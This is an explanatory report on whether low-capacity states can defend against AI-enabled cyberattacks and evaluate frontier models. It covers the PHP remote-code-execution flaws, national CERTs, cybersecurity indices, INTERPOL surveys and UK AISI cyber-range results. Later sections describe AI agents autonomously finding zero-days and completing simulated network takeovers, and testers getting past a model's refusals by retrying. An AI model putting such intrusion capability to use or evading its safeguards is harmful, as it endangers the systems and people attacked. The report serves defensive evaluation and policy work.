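# Can low-capacity states defend against AI-enabled cyberattacks and evaluate the AI behind them?

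## Background: national cyber defence and the testing of AI models

National cyber defence is the work a state does to protect the computer systems its people depend on. Private firms own many of these systems, and in a good number of smaller or poorer countries foreign firms built the networks and still run them, so much of this work is outside the state's control. AI has made attacks easier. Criminals use it to write fraudulent messages and imitate voices, and AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little human direction) can now do much of a break-in. A state with few specialists therefore has to defend itself against such attacks and also find out what the AI systems behind them can do, either by testing the systems itself or by interpreting tests that others have run.

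### Flaws, exploits and patches

A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets someone make the program do what its developers never intended, such as reveal a password file. An exploit is the code or sequence of steps that takes advantage of a vulnerability, and a patch is a correction to the program. The worst vulnerabilities allow remote code execution, which lets an attacker run commands on someone else's machine from a distance. Security specialists call a vulnerability a zero-day when attackers find it before anyone who could fix it knows about it. *Zero day attack*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, defines such an attack as one on a previously unknown vulnerability in hardware, firmware or software.

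Finding a software flaw used to take training. In *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before*, Otto (2026) described how a reporter with no coding experience used two free AI models to find a critical flaw in six hours. The flaw was in WPIDE, a WordPress add-on used by more than 40,000 sites. *Daybreak*, OpenAI's account of its programme for defenders, explains that someone must then confirm the flaw, work out its impact, write and test a patch, coordinate the announcement and help people install the patch.

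A flaw in PHP, the programming language behind some 70% of websites, took about two years to pass through those steps, and on many sites it will never complete them. PHP caps the memory each request may use. According to The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), the maintainers' own account, a request that hit the cap at a particular moment could leave half-prepared data behind, which PHP would later treat as valid. Under the right conditions, an attacker could use this to run code on the server without logging in.

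The PHP flaw surfaced in 2024, around the time of an outside security audit. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reported that work on a fix stalled and restarted for months. Every possible fix threatened to break existing sites, open a new way of crashing servers, or force changes on outside add-ons that nobody could coordinate, and nobody yet knew how to turn the flaw into a takeover. The danger became clear on 11 August 2026, when a researcher at the security firm Calif reported this flaw and a related one after AI tools had gone over PHP's code. OpenAI and the security firms Wiz and Trail of Bits found the same flaws in their own audits. Krebs (2026), in *Widespread PHP Flaw May Cause Many Site Outages Today*, quoted the Wiz researchers, who said the exploit was at the edge of what human researchers could manage and that frontier models,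 the most capable general-purpose AI models of the time, had substantially lowered that barrier. If several teams of defenders could reach the same result within months, attackers with similar tools could probably have done so too.

The maintainers kept the details quiet for ten weeks while they prepared the patch, a practice known as an embargo. The embargo broke down in the last few days. Rumours spread on social media from 19 October, and Calif mistakenly published a video of its exploit at work. By the Foundation's account, the software supplier Chainguard released files containing the fix early on 21 October, before everyone else had it. Even a rumour can now help attackers find a flaw. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, relayed the experience of a developer whose AI agents found a different flaw from a rough idea of what it was about. A released patch gives attackers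 more to go on, because they can compare the old code with the new and see what changed. With AI, most attackers can build a working exploit from a patch in under an hour, according to Greig (2026), in *Hundreds of websites taken offline as concern grows over two PHP vulnerabilities*.

PHP released the patch on 21 October. In reports from that day, Krebs wrote that attackers were already exploiting the flaws, but an analyst at the firm watchTowr told Greig that attackers had made many attempts, with tools that AI had helped to write, and had not yet succeeded. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempt made four days before the patch.

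So far the repair covers only PHP 8.2 and later, although the flaws reach back to version 5.4. Greig cited a count of 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, at least 758,000 of them on versions that no longer receive updates. Cisco's security researchers estimated that about half of the vulnerable systems may never get a patch. In November the maintainers fixed seven more critical flaws. One of these fixes completed a repair that October's patch had left unfinished (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*), so owners who had updated promptly had to update again.

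### What a national CERT does

In most countries, a national CERT (computer emergency response team) is responsible for passing on such warnings. Many governments use the name CSIRT or CIRT instead. *Introduction to Computer Security Incident Response Teams (CSIRTs)* (2023), a guide for new staff by DCAF, a Geneva centre on security governance, treats these as different names for teams with the same objective. There is no agreed definition, but Dominioni and Hinkel's *Strengthening National CSIRT Cooperation*, a brief from the UN's disarmament research institute, describes a team that the state formally designates as its central point for coordinating the response to incidents.

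A national computer emergency response team (CERT) warns people of new threats, coordinates the parties involved in a large incident, helps to contain the damage, and supports recovery. It is also the contact point for foreign teams. Some national CERTs serve government, network operators, companies and the general public, while others serve only some of these. Where a state has no national CERT, the team that looks after the government's own networks may take on the role. In Africa, a regional body, the African Forum of Computer Emergency Response Teams, can act as a last resort.

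A national CERT usually cannot order a company to repair its systems. Dominioni and Hinkel found that most national teams hold some kind of executive authority within government, and some countries legally require other response teams to report incidents. Elsewhere, the national team depends on what others choose to share. Their brief recommends that states give national teams legal authority to request information, which suggests that many lack it. Even a strong agency mostly advises the private sector. In *Critical security issue affecting PHP*, published before the PHP patch came out, Britain's NCSC encouraged organisations to prepare to update immediately and said that those unable to update should "consider" taking systems offline. Several governments did take down some of their own websites, which they had the authority to do.

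A government's orders also apply only within its own borders. When the US government told its agencies in November to patch a flaw that hackers had been using, the instruction did not apply to a hospital abroad with the same software. A national CERT that needs a foreign hosting company to act can only ask, often through its counterpart in that company's country. Dominioni and Hinkel report that some teams answer such requests only when the incident is spreading to their own country.

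### Fraud and intrusion

The US instruction followed an AI-enabled attack, meaning any fraud or intrusion in which an AI system does part of the work. Some of these attacks try to get past a person and others try to get past a machine, and the difference matters a great deal in practice.

Fraud by persuasion deceives a person and does not need a software flaw, so software patches do not stop it. The attacker may send a phishing message (a false message that lures someone into giving up a password or a payment), clone a relative's voice, or invent a customer with forged documents. AI makes these methods cheaper and more convincing. The useful defences are calling back on a known number before sending money, bank identity checks that do not rely on a face or voice, a place for victims to report fraud, and police and courts able to act on the reports.

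Intrusion by AI agents targets machines. Constantin (2026), in *Hackers' AI agents found a zero-day in 11 minutes, Amazon says*, reported that agents controlled by hackers found an unknown flaw on their own in MONAI Label, a tool for annotating medical images. Warning the public would not have stopped that attack. Quick patching helps once a patch exists. Until then, defenders depend on monitoring for unusual behaviour and on dividing the network so that one compromised machine does not give access to all the others.

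Persuasion and intrusion overlap, since a password that someone gave away in a phishing scam can be the first step of an intrusion. GCSCC's *The National AI Cybersecurity Readiness Metric* (2026), a self-assessment tool from Oxford's centre on national cybersecurity capacity, divides them differently. It groups AI-generated phishing with automated hacking and puts deepfake scams in a broader class of crime. That division suits a lawyer classifying offences, but the split between persuasion and intrusion is more useful to a government deciding whom to hire, because bank supervisors and police can do much against persuasion and very little against intrusion.

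### The four tasks of defence

"Defend" covers four tasks, and a state may manage some of them without the rest.

Preventing an attack means keeping it out, mostly by keeping software up to date and closing off systems that do not need to be reachable from the internet. This work is growing. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI is measurably changing the pace at which people discover and exploit flaws. Markovic (2026) reports in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* that monthly disclosures doubled in 2026 and that half of the flaws AI discovered allow remote code execution. Outsiders can do some of the prevention. During the PHP episode, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare set up filters against attack traffic for the websites it serves, and a ministry behind those filters would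 have gained some protection without anyone in its country having to act.

Detection means noticing that an attacker has got in, and it matters more the earlier attacks begin. Wiz expected attackers to use the PHP flaws to plant web shells, hidden control panels through which they can return later. A patch closes the original hole but does not remove a web shell, so an attacker may still have access if the owner updates without checking for one.

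Responding means containing the attack by cutting off the affected machines, finding out how the attacker entered, and warning others who may be next. Speed depends heavily on whether the people involved already know and trust each other. Dominioni and Hinkel describe lack of trust as a widespread obstacle between teams within a country, and a more acute one across borders.

Recovery means getting services running again with clean systems and intact data. It requires the least knowledge of AI from a state, because restoring a land registry from a backup is the same job whether a person or an AI agent damaged it.

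### The four tasks of evaluation

Evaluating the AI behind the attacks also breaks down into four tasks, and only two of them involve running a model.

A capability evaluation measures what an AI model can do at its best. Testers may give the model a series of exercises, or have it attack a simulated network, called a cyber range, and score how far the attack gets. They need access to the model, computing power and security specialists. Access is not a problem with open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run. But some developers release their strongest cyber models only to organisations they have vetted, through restricted-access programmes, and a state outside such a programme cannot test those models.

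Testing a model's safeguards means finding out whether its refusals, filters and account checks hold up against someone determined to misuse it. This requires skill in deception more than in programming, and judgment about what the model should refuse. Otto reported the WordPress flaw, but a thief could have asked the same free models much the same questions. A good result means little for an open-weight model, because anyone with the files can remove the safeguards.

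Judging someone else's test means reading a developer's or another government's results and deciding how much weight to give them. This requires neither access to the model nor much computing power, but it is easy to do badly. CyberMaterial, a security news site, reported that one of OpenAI's cyber models scored 85.6% on CyberGym, which measures whether a model can reproduce known flaws, and 39.5% on ExploitGym, which measures whether it can turn flaws into working exploits. An official who saw only one score would judge the threat very differently depending on which it was. A competent reader would ask which task is closer to a real attack, how many tries the model had, and whether the testers had switched off its safeguards.

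A state can assess its own exposure, meaning what an attacker with such a model could reach in the country, without using AI. NCSC's advice on PHP began with identifying every system that runs the software. This is difficult. InfoQ reported that many operators spent the day of the patch trying to establish whether they ran PHP at all, and a researcher quoted by Greig said that many organisations learn of a forgotten server only when an attacker finds it. The GCSCC metric offers a template for assessment at national level. Its makers drew its 59 indicators, in ten areas, from more than 200 experts and three trials in participating countries. Some indicators cover incident response and crisis planning, and others cover law, public awareness, or dependence on foreign AI suppliers. A government does not need access to any frontier model to go through them, but it does need honest answers from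 operators.

### Low-capacity states

A low-capacity state is one that lacks the people, tools, money or legal authority to carry out a given defensive or evaluative task itself. Capacity is judged task by task, so a state can be low-capacity for testing models and still be able to restore its tax office's systems from backups. A state that buys monitoring from a foreign firm may be well defended while the contract lasts and still have low capacity for detection, because it cannot do the monitoring itself.

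| Task | What a state needs in order to do it itself |
|---|---|
| Prevent | A list of the systems that matter, staff to update them quickly, some legal hold over private operators |
| Detect | Records of network activity, including those that foreign providers keep, and people to read them at all hours |
| Respond | A team with a mandate, contacts at home and abroad, authority to cut off affected systems |
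| Recover | Working backups that someone has tested, spare equipment, people who can rebuild |
| Test a model's capability | Access to the model, computing power, a cyber range, specialists |
| Test a model's safeguards | Access to the model with its protections in place, testers skilled in getting round them |
| Judge someone else's test | A few people who understand the methods, and a report detailed enough to check |
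| Assess its own exposure | A map of systems and suppliers, authority to question operators |

Income is a poor proxy for a state's capacity to defend its networks or evaluate AI. Dominioni and Hinkel list about 145 states that had a national computer emergency response team (CERT) in August 2025. *National CIRT*, a page by ITU, the UN telecommunications agency that helps governments set up these teams, lists 143. Rwanda, Malawi, Uganda, Somalia and South Sudan are on Dominioni and Hinkel's list, while San Marino and Antigua and Barbuda, both high-income countries, are not. Size is surely one reason, since a rich state of a few tens of thousands of people has few specialists to hire. Outside help is another, and ITU says it has established teams in 15 countries, including Uganda and Zambia. The list records only that a team exists, and a team may have just two people, so researchers also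 compile national scores and staffing figures. Wealth doesn't determine which states evaluate AI either. Kenya was a founding member of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, in which government testing bodies work together, but Switzerland was not.

The evidence on what low-capacity states can do comes in seven kinds: indices and surveys, controlled tests of AI models, recorded attacks, theoretical models, country case studies, records of who has had access to restricted models and joined testing bodies, and the texts of the rules. One kind cannot replace another. For example, an index can show that a country has a response team, but only a real attack shows whether the team can cope.

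## What indices and surveys show about national capacity

ITU has scored countries on cybersecurity since 2015. The latest edition of its index, *Global Cybersecurity Index 2024* (2024), covers ITU's 193 member states and the State of Palestine. GCSCC, the Oxford centre, and INTERPOL, the international police organisation, look more closely at fewer countries. GCSCC holds workshops with officials, and INTERPOL sends questionnaires to police forces. All three rely mainly on what officials report about their own country.

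### How ITU builds its index

ITU sorts a country's cybersecurity work into five pillars, each worth 20 of the 100 points. The legal pillar covers laws on cybercrime, data protection and critical infrastructure. The technical pillar covers response teams and security standards, and the organisational pillar covers the national strategy and the agency that carries it out. Capacity development covers training, school and university courses, and public awareness campaigns. Cooperation covers agreements between agencies, with companies and with other states.

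The questionnaire has 83 questions, one of them unscored. Governments can answer yes, no, or "partial/in progress", and must support each answer with evidence such as a link, a document or a photograph. An official called the focal point gathers each country's answers, and ITU's staff check them and send back anything doubtful. In the fifth edition, 172 countries named a focal point. Where a country did not respond, the staff looked for the answers in public sources, so a government that publishes little online probably scored below its real level.

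While checking the answers, ITU found that many countries had joined, or were joining, international agreements that their focal points did not know about. A score can therefore depend a good deal on how well one official knows the rest of the government.

To set the weight of each question, ITU asked about 140 experts to spread a fixed budget of points over the questions in their field, then averaged the results. Governments were not shown the weights while they were answering. Each pillar's score is the weighted sum of its answers, scaled to a maximum of 20. The final score is the sum of the pillar scores, so strength in one pillar makes up for weakness in another. A country with full marks for laws, organisation and cooperation but none for response teams or training would score 60, which would put it in the third of ITU's five tiers, alongside New Zealand.

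| Tier | Score | Countries | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, "role-modelling" | 95 to 100 | 46 | Rwanda, Kenya, Singapore, United States |
| 2, "advancing" | 85 to under 95 | 29 | Benin, Zambia, Canada, Switzerland |
| 3, "establishing" | 55 to under 85 | 49 | Malawi, Uganda, New Zealand, Ukraine |
| 4, "evolving" | 20 to under 55 | 56 | Somalia, Namibia, Argentina, Liechtenstein |
| 5, "building" | under 20 | 14 | Burundi, Yemen, Antigua and Barbuda, the Vatican |

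ITU used to rank countries individually. It switched to tiers because its member states asked it to, and partly because the differences between neighbouring scores were often smaller than the likely error.

### Response teams, and poorer countries in the top tier

ITU counted 139 countries with an active national response team, up from 109 in the 2021 edition, and 55 with none. Later lists, with 143 and 145 teams, suggest that the number is still rising slowly. Teams were more common in richer countries. About 89% of high-income countries had one, compared with 70% of upper-middle-income, 67% of lower-middle-income and 46% of low-income countries.

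The least developed countries, a UN category of the poorest and most fragile economies, have improved too. In its press release for the index, *Countries strengthening cybersecurity efforts, but increased action still required* (2024), ITU put the group's average at the level many other developing countries had reached in 2021. The group is therefore about three years behind those countries, if they have kept improving. ITU also found shortages of skills, staff, equipment and money in every region.

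Of the 46 countries in the top tier, 11 were low- or lower-middle-income under the World Bank's 2024 classification. Rwanda was the only low-income country. Bangladesh, Egypt, Ghana, India, Jordan, Kenya, Morocco, Pakistan, Tanzania and Viet Nam were lower-middle-income. Canada and Switzerland are one tier lower, and Ukraine is two tiers lower, although it has spent years defending its networks against Russian attacks.

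These placings make sense as a measure of commitment, which is what ITU says the index measures. The pillars for law, organisation and cooperation account for 60 of the 100 points, and a government can earn most of those by passing laws, adopting a strategy and signing agreements. These steps cost far less than keeping analysts on shift overnight. ITU warns that the index "does not measure the quality of actions", only whether a measure exists fully, partly or not at all.

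Countries that answer "yes" to having a strategy or response team vary widely in what they have in place. Of the 132 countries with a national cybersecurity strategy, only 85 had one that included an action plan, a role for outside stakeholders, a plan for keeping it up to date and provisions on critical infrastructure. Nineteen countries had a strategy with an action plan but had carried out no national security audit. ITU noted that many response teams had joined regional drills but had never run one at home.

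ITU's report also includes a few external measurements that do not depend on anyone's answers. In November 2023 the security firm Dreamlab Technologies checked how many internet providers had set up DNSSEC, which guards against forged replies when a computer looks up a web address. In Africa, the region whose scores had risen most since 2021, 0.43% had done so, compared with 1.52% in Asia and the Pacific, which has 11 countries in the top tier, and 11.28% in Europe. DNSSEC adoption is a narrow test, but it suggests that scores and daily practice are only loosely connected.

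The answers also date from 2023 and 2024, before AI agents could carry out much of a break-in. According to ITU's *Invitation to participate in the sixth edition of the Global Cybersecurity Index* (2026), governments are filling in the next questionnaire between August and December 2026. ITU expects to check answers until June 2027 and publish in late 2027, when the newest answers will be about a year old.

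### Oxford's maturity model

GCSCC's Cybersecurity Capacity Maturity Model for Nations relies more on discussion than on documents. Albayaydh and Flechais (2026), who have both taken part in these reviews, describe the process in *From Maturity Models to Ground Truth*. Researchers hold a series of workshops with officials, regulators, companies and civil society groups, covering five dimensions: policy and strategy; culture and society; education and skills; law and regulation; and standards, organisations and technologies. Each dimension is divided into factors, and each factor into smaller aspects. The researchers then place the country at one of five stages (start-up, formative, established, strategic or dynamic), depending on what the participants agree or disagree about.

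Group discussion has an advantage over a questionnaire because a bank's security chief can object when an official describes a reporting line that nobody uses. But most participants come from institutions and have reasons to be polite about one another. GCSCC and its partners have used the model more than 120 times in over 85 countries.

The Inter-American Development Bank (IDB) and the Organization of American States (OAS) have published three rounds of results for Latin America and the Caribbean, in 2016, 2020 and 2025. The latest, the *2025 Cybersecurity Report*, covers 30 countries. GCSCC reported in *Third OAS–IDB Cybersecurity Report 2025 based on CMM published* (2025) that the region had improved on all five dimensions since 2020 and that the gap between countries had narrowed. Incident response and crisis management grew significantly, as did national strategies, awareness-raising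 and channels for reporting incidents, according to CaribMagPlus' *The IDB said region is maturing on cybersecurity*.

IDB nevertheless described the region as still vulnerable, and named workforce development and coordination between sectors among the causes. ITU's index likewise put 18 of the region's countries in its fourth tier and only Brazil in its first. Repeating the same assessment makes the trend more believable than a single score, though some of the rise may come from officials learning what the assessors look for.

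### Oxford's AI metric, and what happened in Mongolia

In March 2026 GCSCC published its National AI Cybersecurity Readiness Metric, a self-assessment tool with 59 indicators. Some are demanding, such as the one requiring that national systems for preventing, detecting and responding to incidents have the resources and updated capabilities to manage AI risks. But about a fifth require only that someone has considered an issue, such as how AI tools might help the country's response teams. The published metric has no stages or points, so a government cannot use it to compare itself with its neighbours.

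The metric also leaves out most of AI evaluation. A government working through the 59 indicators would assess its own exposure to AI-related risks, but none of them covers whether the country can test an AI model's capabilities and safeguards or judge a developer's own tests. A state could score very well without being able to tell how dangerous a new model is.

Mongolia was the first country to pilot GCSCC's AI cybersecurity readiness metric. GCSCC had reviewed the country with the maturity model in October 2024, and it returned in February 2025 to present the results to more than 200 people and run the pilot. *First Trial of AI Cybersecurity Readiness Metric Completed in Mongolia* describes the pilot as a one-day workshop in which people from government, industry, regulators, civil society and universities discussed the indicators together. The researchers then wrote a report with recommendations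 for the government.

A year later, GCSCC's *Reviewing the Impacts of National AI Readiness Assessments* (2026) credited the trial with helping to make AI a policy priority. Mongolia had declared 2026 its "Year of Big Data and AI", was writing a national AI strategy and had opened an AI academy. Its incident responders had become more aware that attackers were automating their work. GCSCC, which designed the metric, collected the evidence for all this itself, as testimony from participants and partners. Mongolia may well have done most of these things anyway, as many governments without a readiness workshop have. GCSCC expects tangible results only over time. It has since held a workshop in South Africa and worked with Mexico's government on the same subject.

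### INTERPOL's survey of Africa

Police forces mostly see cyberattacks after they have succeeded. For its *African Cyberthreat Assessment Report*, INTERPOL (2026) surveyed 49 African member countries in 2025, and 36 replied. Most answers came from police, and some from national cybersecurity units and judicial authorities. Reply rates ranged from 94% in West Africa and 85% in Southern Africa to 63% in Central Africa and 56% in East Africa. Forces with very few staff may be the least likely to fill in a long questionnaire, in which case the results overstate the continent's capacity.

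Even so, the results are bleak. The table gives INTERPOL's percentages and the number of countries, out of 36, that each represents.

| What respondents reported | Share | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| Not enough digital forensics tools | 94% | 34 |
| Lack of technical expertise as the main barrier to using AI tools | 92% | 33 |
| Cross-border cooperation as the biggest barrier to investigations | 89% | 32 |
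| Inadequate budgets, equipment and specialised staff | 78% | 28 |
| Slow exchange of data between agencies | 72% | 26 |
| Use of AI for threat detection | 33% | 12 |
| Forensic units with working knowledge of AI-driven threats | 22% | 8 |
| A cybercrime unit of more than 100 people | 17% | 6 |
| Intelligence analysts with advanced AI expertise | 8% | 3 |

Digital forensics means recovering evidence from phones, computers and networks in a form a court will accept. A police force without forensic tools can take a victim's complaint but often cannot build a case. Many of the cybercrime units have fewer than ten people.

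In two rows, the percentages probably refer to countries rather than to forensic units or analysts. INTERPOL wrote that 22% of forensic units have working knowledge of AI-driven threats and that 8% of analysts have advanced expertise, which suggests that the units and analysts were tested. It is more likely that eight countries described their forensic units, and three their analysts, in these terms. The percentages match those counts exactly, and a survey with one reply per country is unlikely to have produced a count of individual analysts.

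Some survey answers also change more than actual conditions plausibly could. The share of countries reporting improved partnerships with private companies fell to 44%, from 89% in earlier assessments. The respondents or the question may have changed. A swing that large is a reason not to read much into a change of a few points from one year to the next.

The survey barely covers network defence, because police investigate crimes and do not usually secure networks. One question covers how well police work with the national CERT. Cooperation was high in East Africa, moderate in West Africa, mixed in Southern Africa and weak in Central Africa. This cooperation matters most for fraud by persuasion, where much of the defence falls to the police.

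INTERPOL's report also cites Microsoft figures, separate from the survey, on cybercrime in Africa. Losses rose from $192 million in 2024 to $484 million in 2025, while the number of identified victims rose from 35,000 to 87,000. INTERPOL's researchers consulted the Microsoft report in December 2025, so the 2025 figures cannot cover the whole year. Losses per identified victim were about $5,500 in both years, so almost all of the rise in losses came from a larger number of identified victims.

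INTERPOL attributes the rise mainly to AI-assisted scams, stolen passwords and automated deception. That may be right, but the totals would also rise if police identified more victims. The true total is unknown, and INTERPOL's report contains a second estimate of at least $5 billion in direct damage in 2025, about ten times the first.

### Does AI enable 55% of cybercrime?

According to the African report, 55% of cybercrime cases in 2025 involved AI, "47 per cent occasionally, 8 per cent frequently". This breakdown doesn't make sense for individual cases, because each one either involves AI or doesn't.

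INTERPOL's chart accompanying the claim sorts the answers into frequently, occasionally, rarely, never and not sure, which are the choices one would offer an official when asking how often AI turns up in their cases. The percentages also fit a count of countries, since 17 of 36 is 47% and three of 36 is 8%. So 20 countries reported seeing AI in their cases at least occasionally, and the other 16 answered rarely, never or not sure, or gave no answer.

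That finding is useful but much weaker. A force that came across AI in one case out of fifty could reasonably have answered "occasionally", so the true share of cases might be a few per cent or well over half. INTERPOL calls the 55% a dramatic increase on previous years but gives no earlier figure for comparison.

The respondents may not be good judges of whether a crime involved AI, since few of them reported any working knowledge of AI-driven threats. A well-written phishing message doesn't show whether a person or a program wrote it, so investigators will miss some uses of AI and may blame AI for scams that people wrote. The survey doesn't show which mistake is more common. The 55% suggests that most African police forces have encountered AI-enabled crime, but it isn't a sound basis for budgets that depend on how much of that crime there is.

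### Asia and the Pacific

INTERPOL ran a similar survey in Asia and the South Pacific, using information from 18 countries covering January 2024 to March 2025. Two-thirds of them had adopted AI tools for predictive analysis, forensics or threat detection, according to a June 2026 press release on the *Asia and South Pacific Cyberthreat Assessment Report* (INTERPOL, 2026). The African figure for threat detection was one-third, but the Asian figure combines several uses, so the gap between the regions is probably smaller than it looks.

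Forensic tools, specialised training and technical staff are commonly in short supply. INTERPOL found that some countries in the region had comparatively advanced institutions, while many developing countries and small island states were badly short of resources. ITU's tiers show the same spread, with Singapore, Japan and Malaysia in the top tier, Tonga, Samoa and Tuvalu in the fourth, and Solomon Islands and the Marshall Islands in the fifth.

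INTERPOL made the same kind of mistake here as it did with the 55%. In the release's headline, it put cybercrime at over 30% of all recorded crime across the region. According to the text of the release, more than half of the countries surveyed put cybercrime at 30% of their own recorded crime. Calculating a regional share would require the number of crimes in each country, and countries record crime very differently.

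### How many specialists there are

These indices and surveys contain few counts of cybersecurity workers, and those counts vary in age and coverage. The broadest figures come from a study by ISC2, a professional association for security specialists, which ITU cites. It found that the world's cybersecurity workforce grew by 8.7% between 2022 and 2023, while the gap between the workers employers needed and those available grew by 12.6%. Both are global growth rates from three years ago, so neither gives the number of specialists in a country such as Malawi.

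INTERPOL's staffing bands for 2025 are newer and more useful, but they cover only police units. ITU reports that 123 countries offered training for cybersecurity professionals in 2023–24, up from 105 in the 2021 edition, and that 137 had university courses in the subject. These figures don't show how many people finished the courses, or how many of them then took better-paid jobs abroad. For a small state, losing two or three good people could matter more than having a degree programme.

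### Whether a higher score means fewer or milder attacks

Governments presumably want a higher score because they expect it to go with fewer successful attacks. Neither ITU's 2024 report nor GCSCC's review of Mongolia compares scores with incidents to check this. ITU describes its index as a complement to measures such as the number of attacks, and suggests that countries compare the two. After five editions, ITU still lists two fairly basic questions as topics for further research, namely how to judge the effects of capacity-building in the short term and what a response team needs to do at a given level of digitalisation.

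Comparing countries by recorded attacks would probably mislead, because it could easily make the better-prepared countries look worse. In INTERPOL's African survey, 89% of respondents said underreporting was a persistent problem. INTERPOL named only five countries that require organisations to disclose incidents within three days: Ghana, Kenya, Mauritius, Nigeria and South Africa. Three of the five are in ITU's top tier, so countries with higher scores tend to be the ones where attacks are recorded.

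Data from security firms have a similar bias. Of the ransomware detections that the firm TrendAI recorded in Africa, 92% were in South Africa. (Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays.) South Africa's large, well-connected economy does attract attackers, but a firm can detect attacks only where it has sensors or customers. INTERPOL suspects that the low numbers from Central Africa are due more to underreporting than to a lack of attacks.

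A fairer test would use data that outsiders can collect without the country's help. The Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that scans the internet for exposed systems, found more than 6,000 exploitable vulnerabilities across Africa in 2025, most of them old and well known. South Africa had 43.6% of them, Kenya 11.9% and Nigeria 9.1%, but these are also the countries with the most internet users, so researchers would have to divide each country's count by its number of systems online. They could then measure, for instance, the share of each country's PHP servers still unpatched a month after the October 2026 release, and check whether it was lower in ITU's higher tiers. Such a test would be useful, though it would cover only prevention.

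Low scores are probably more informative than high ones. A country without a national response team has nobody responsible for passing on warnings, which is a real gap however good the teams elsewhere are. A country with full marks has a team, a law and a strategy, but may or may not be able to cope with a serious attack. AI-readiness scores need extra caution. Albayaydh and Flechais cite a comparison of seven leading AI-readiness indices that found an average correlation of only 33% to 47% between them, so a country's standing depends heavily on which index is used.

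### What maturity scores miss at home

Albayaydh and Flechais criticise national scores for a different reason, which is that even real institutions may never reach the people they are meant to protect. They call this the "last-mile governance gap", and their main evidence is fieldwork on smart-home devices in Jordan. Although Jordan has a data protection law, household members and visitors often did not know that a device was recording them and had no practical way to object. Domestic workers and children had the least say, because whoever bought the device controlled it. Separate studies found similar problems among migrant domestic workers in China and smart-home users in Kenya.

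The same paper also checks whether Oxford's own country reviews describe these problems, using 15 published reports that range from Bhutan and the Gambia at the lowest stages to Switzerland and the United Kingdom near the top. Fourteen clearly described gaps in ordinary users' awareness, and twelve clearly described reporting channels that existed on paper but that people rarely used or struggled to find. In the Gambia, participants did not trust the regulator's hotline as the right place to call. In Switzerland, reporting was spread over so many authorities that users might not find the correct one. Only cost seemed to depend on national wealth. Most of the reports on poorer countries discussed it, and the British and Swiss reports did not.

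None of the 15 reports examined who in a household controls a device and who only lives with it. The paper attributes this to the workshop method, since officials and company representatives can describe a law but not what happens in other people's homes.

The study is more suggestive than conclusive. It uses 15 reports from 2015 to 2020, out of more than 20 available. An AI tool did the first round of coding and the researchers checked it, with no independent second reader. The fieldwork is about privacy in the home, which is quite different from a break-in at a power company. It is relevant to national defence against fraud by persuasion, such as a cloned voice or a fake bank message. This kind of fraud reaches people at home, and the state's help is of little use to them if they do not know whom to call.

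Albayaydh and Flechais propose that future reviews include a short household survey in a few districts to find out whether people can name a right they have or a place to complain. They also propose sending testers to lodge a complaint as an ordinary resident would and counting the steps it takes. A government could use the same methods to check its fraud reporting without waiting for Oxford or ITU, and would need no AI expertise.

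## What controlled tests show about AI in attack and defence

National scores describe a country's defences but not the tools attackers can use against them. To measure those tools, researchers have an AI model attack a target they have built and record how far it gets. Much of the detailed public evidence comes from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models before and after their release. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

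The simplest tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a system and find a hidden piece of text. Testers can automate them, which helps because developers often give UK AISI only a short time with a new model before release, according to *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a 2025 talk. Models now do well even on the hardest challenges. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's model succeeded on 73% of expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. Digital Today, a Korean news site, reported later AISI figures of 71.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 68.6% for Mythos Preview. The two models are about level, since the 2.8-point gap between them is smaller than the 4.4-point difference between AISI's two figures for Mythos Preview.

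Each challenge tests a skill in isolation. An intruder in a real network has to find the machines, steal passwords, move from one section to the next and recover when something fails. Cyber ranges test this whole sequence, because a model that is good at each step may still fail to combine them.

### How a cyber range test works

AISI's most widely reported range, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network of about 20 machines divided into four sections, or subnets. Its builders planted weaknesses that form a 32-step route to full control of the network. They estimate that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the route.

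The model starts with access to the network, so the test skips the phishing message or stolen password that often begins a real intrusion. Testers give it a goal and tools for running commands, then leave it to work alone. An attempt ends when the model takes over the network or uses up its budget, usually 100 million tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes). AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6.

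Testers usually run a model ten times, then report the average step reached and the number of runs that finished. The number of finished runs matters more to an attacker because it determines the cost of each success. At $85 a run, a model that finished one run in ten would cost about $850 per completed attack, and one that finished seven in ten would cost about $120. But ten runs is a small sample, so one success in ten is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%.

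Testers also switch off the developer's safeguards, because refusals would hide how much a model can do. For a closed model, the results apply to attackers who have found a way past the safeguards, which most users of the public version have not. Public use of open-weight models is much closer to the test conditions. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused one of AISI's tasks, and the testers got past this by trying again.

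### Results from March to July 2026

In March 2026 Britain's NCSC summarised eighteen months of progress on a simulated attack of this kind. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that the best public models had gone from almost no progress to completing more than half of the attack, though none finished it. The best model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps as the best model eighteen months earlier, and a full attempt cost about £65. Models did much worse in phases such as reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code) and when they had to manage several processes at once. They also tended to be noisy, so a watching defender could detect them fairly easily.

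Anthropic announced Mythos Preview eight days after the NCSC's post. It became the first model to finish The Last Ones, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The table combines AISI's results with those from the joint assessment that CAISI (2026) published in July.

| Model | Open-weight? | Average step reached, of 32 | Finished attempts, of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | No | 16 | 0 |
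| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | No | 22 | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | No | Not given | 3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | No | Not given | 6 |
| GLM-5.2 | Yes | 11 | None reported |
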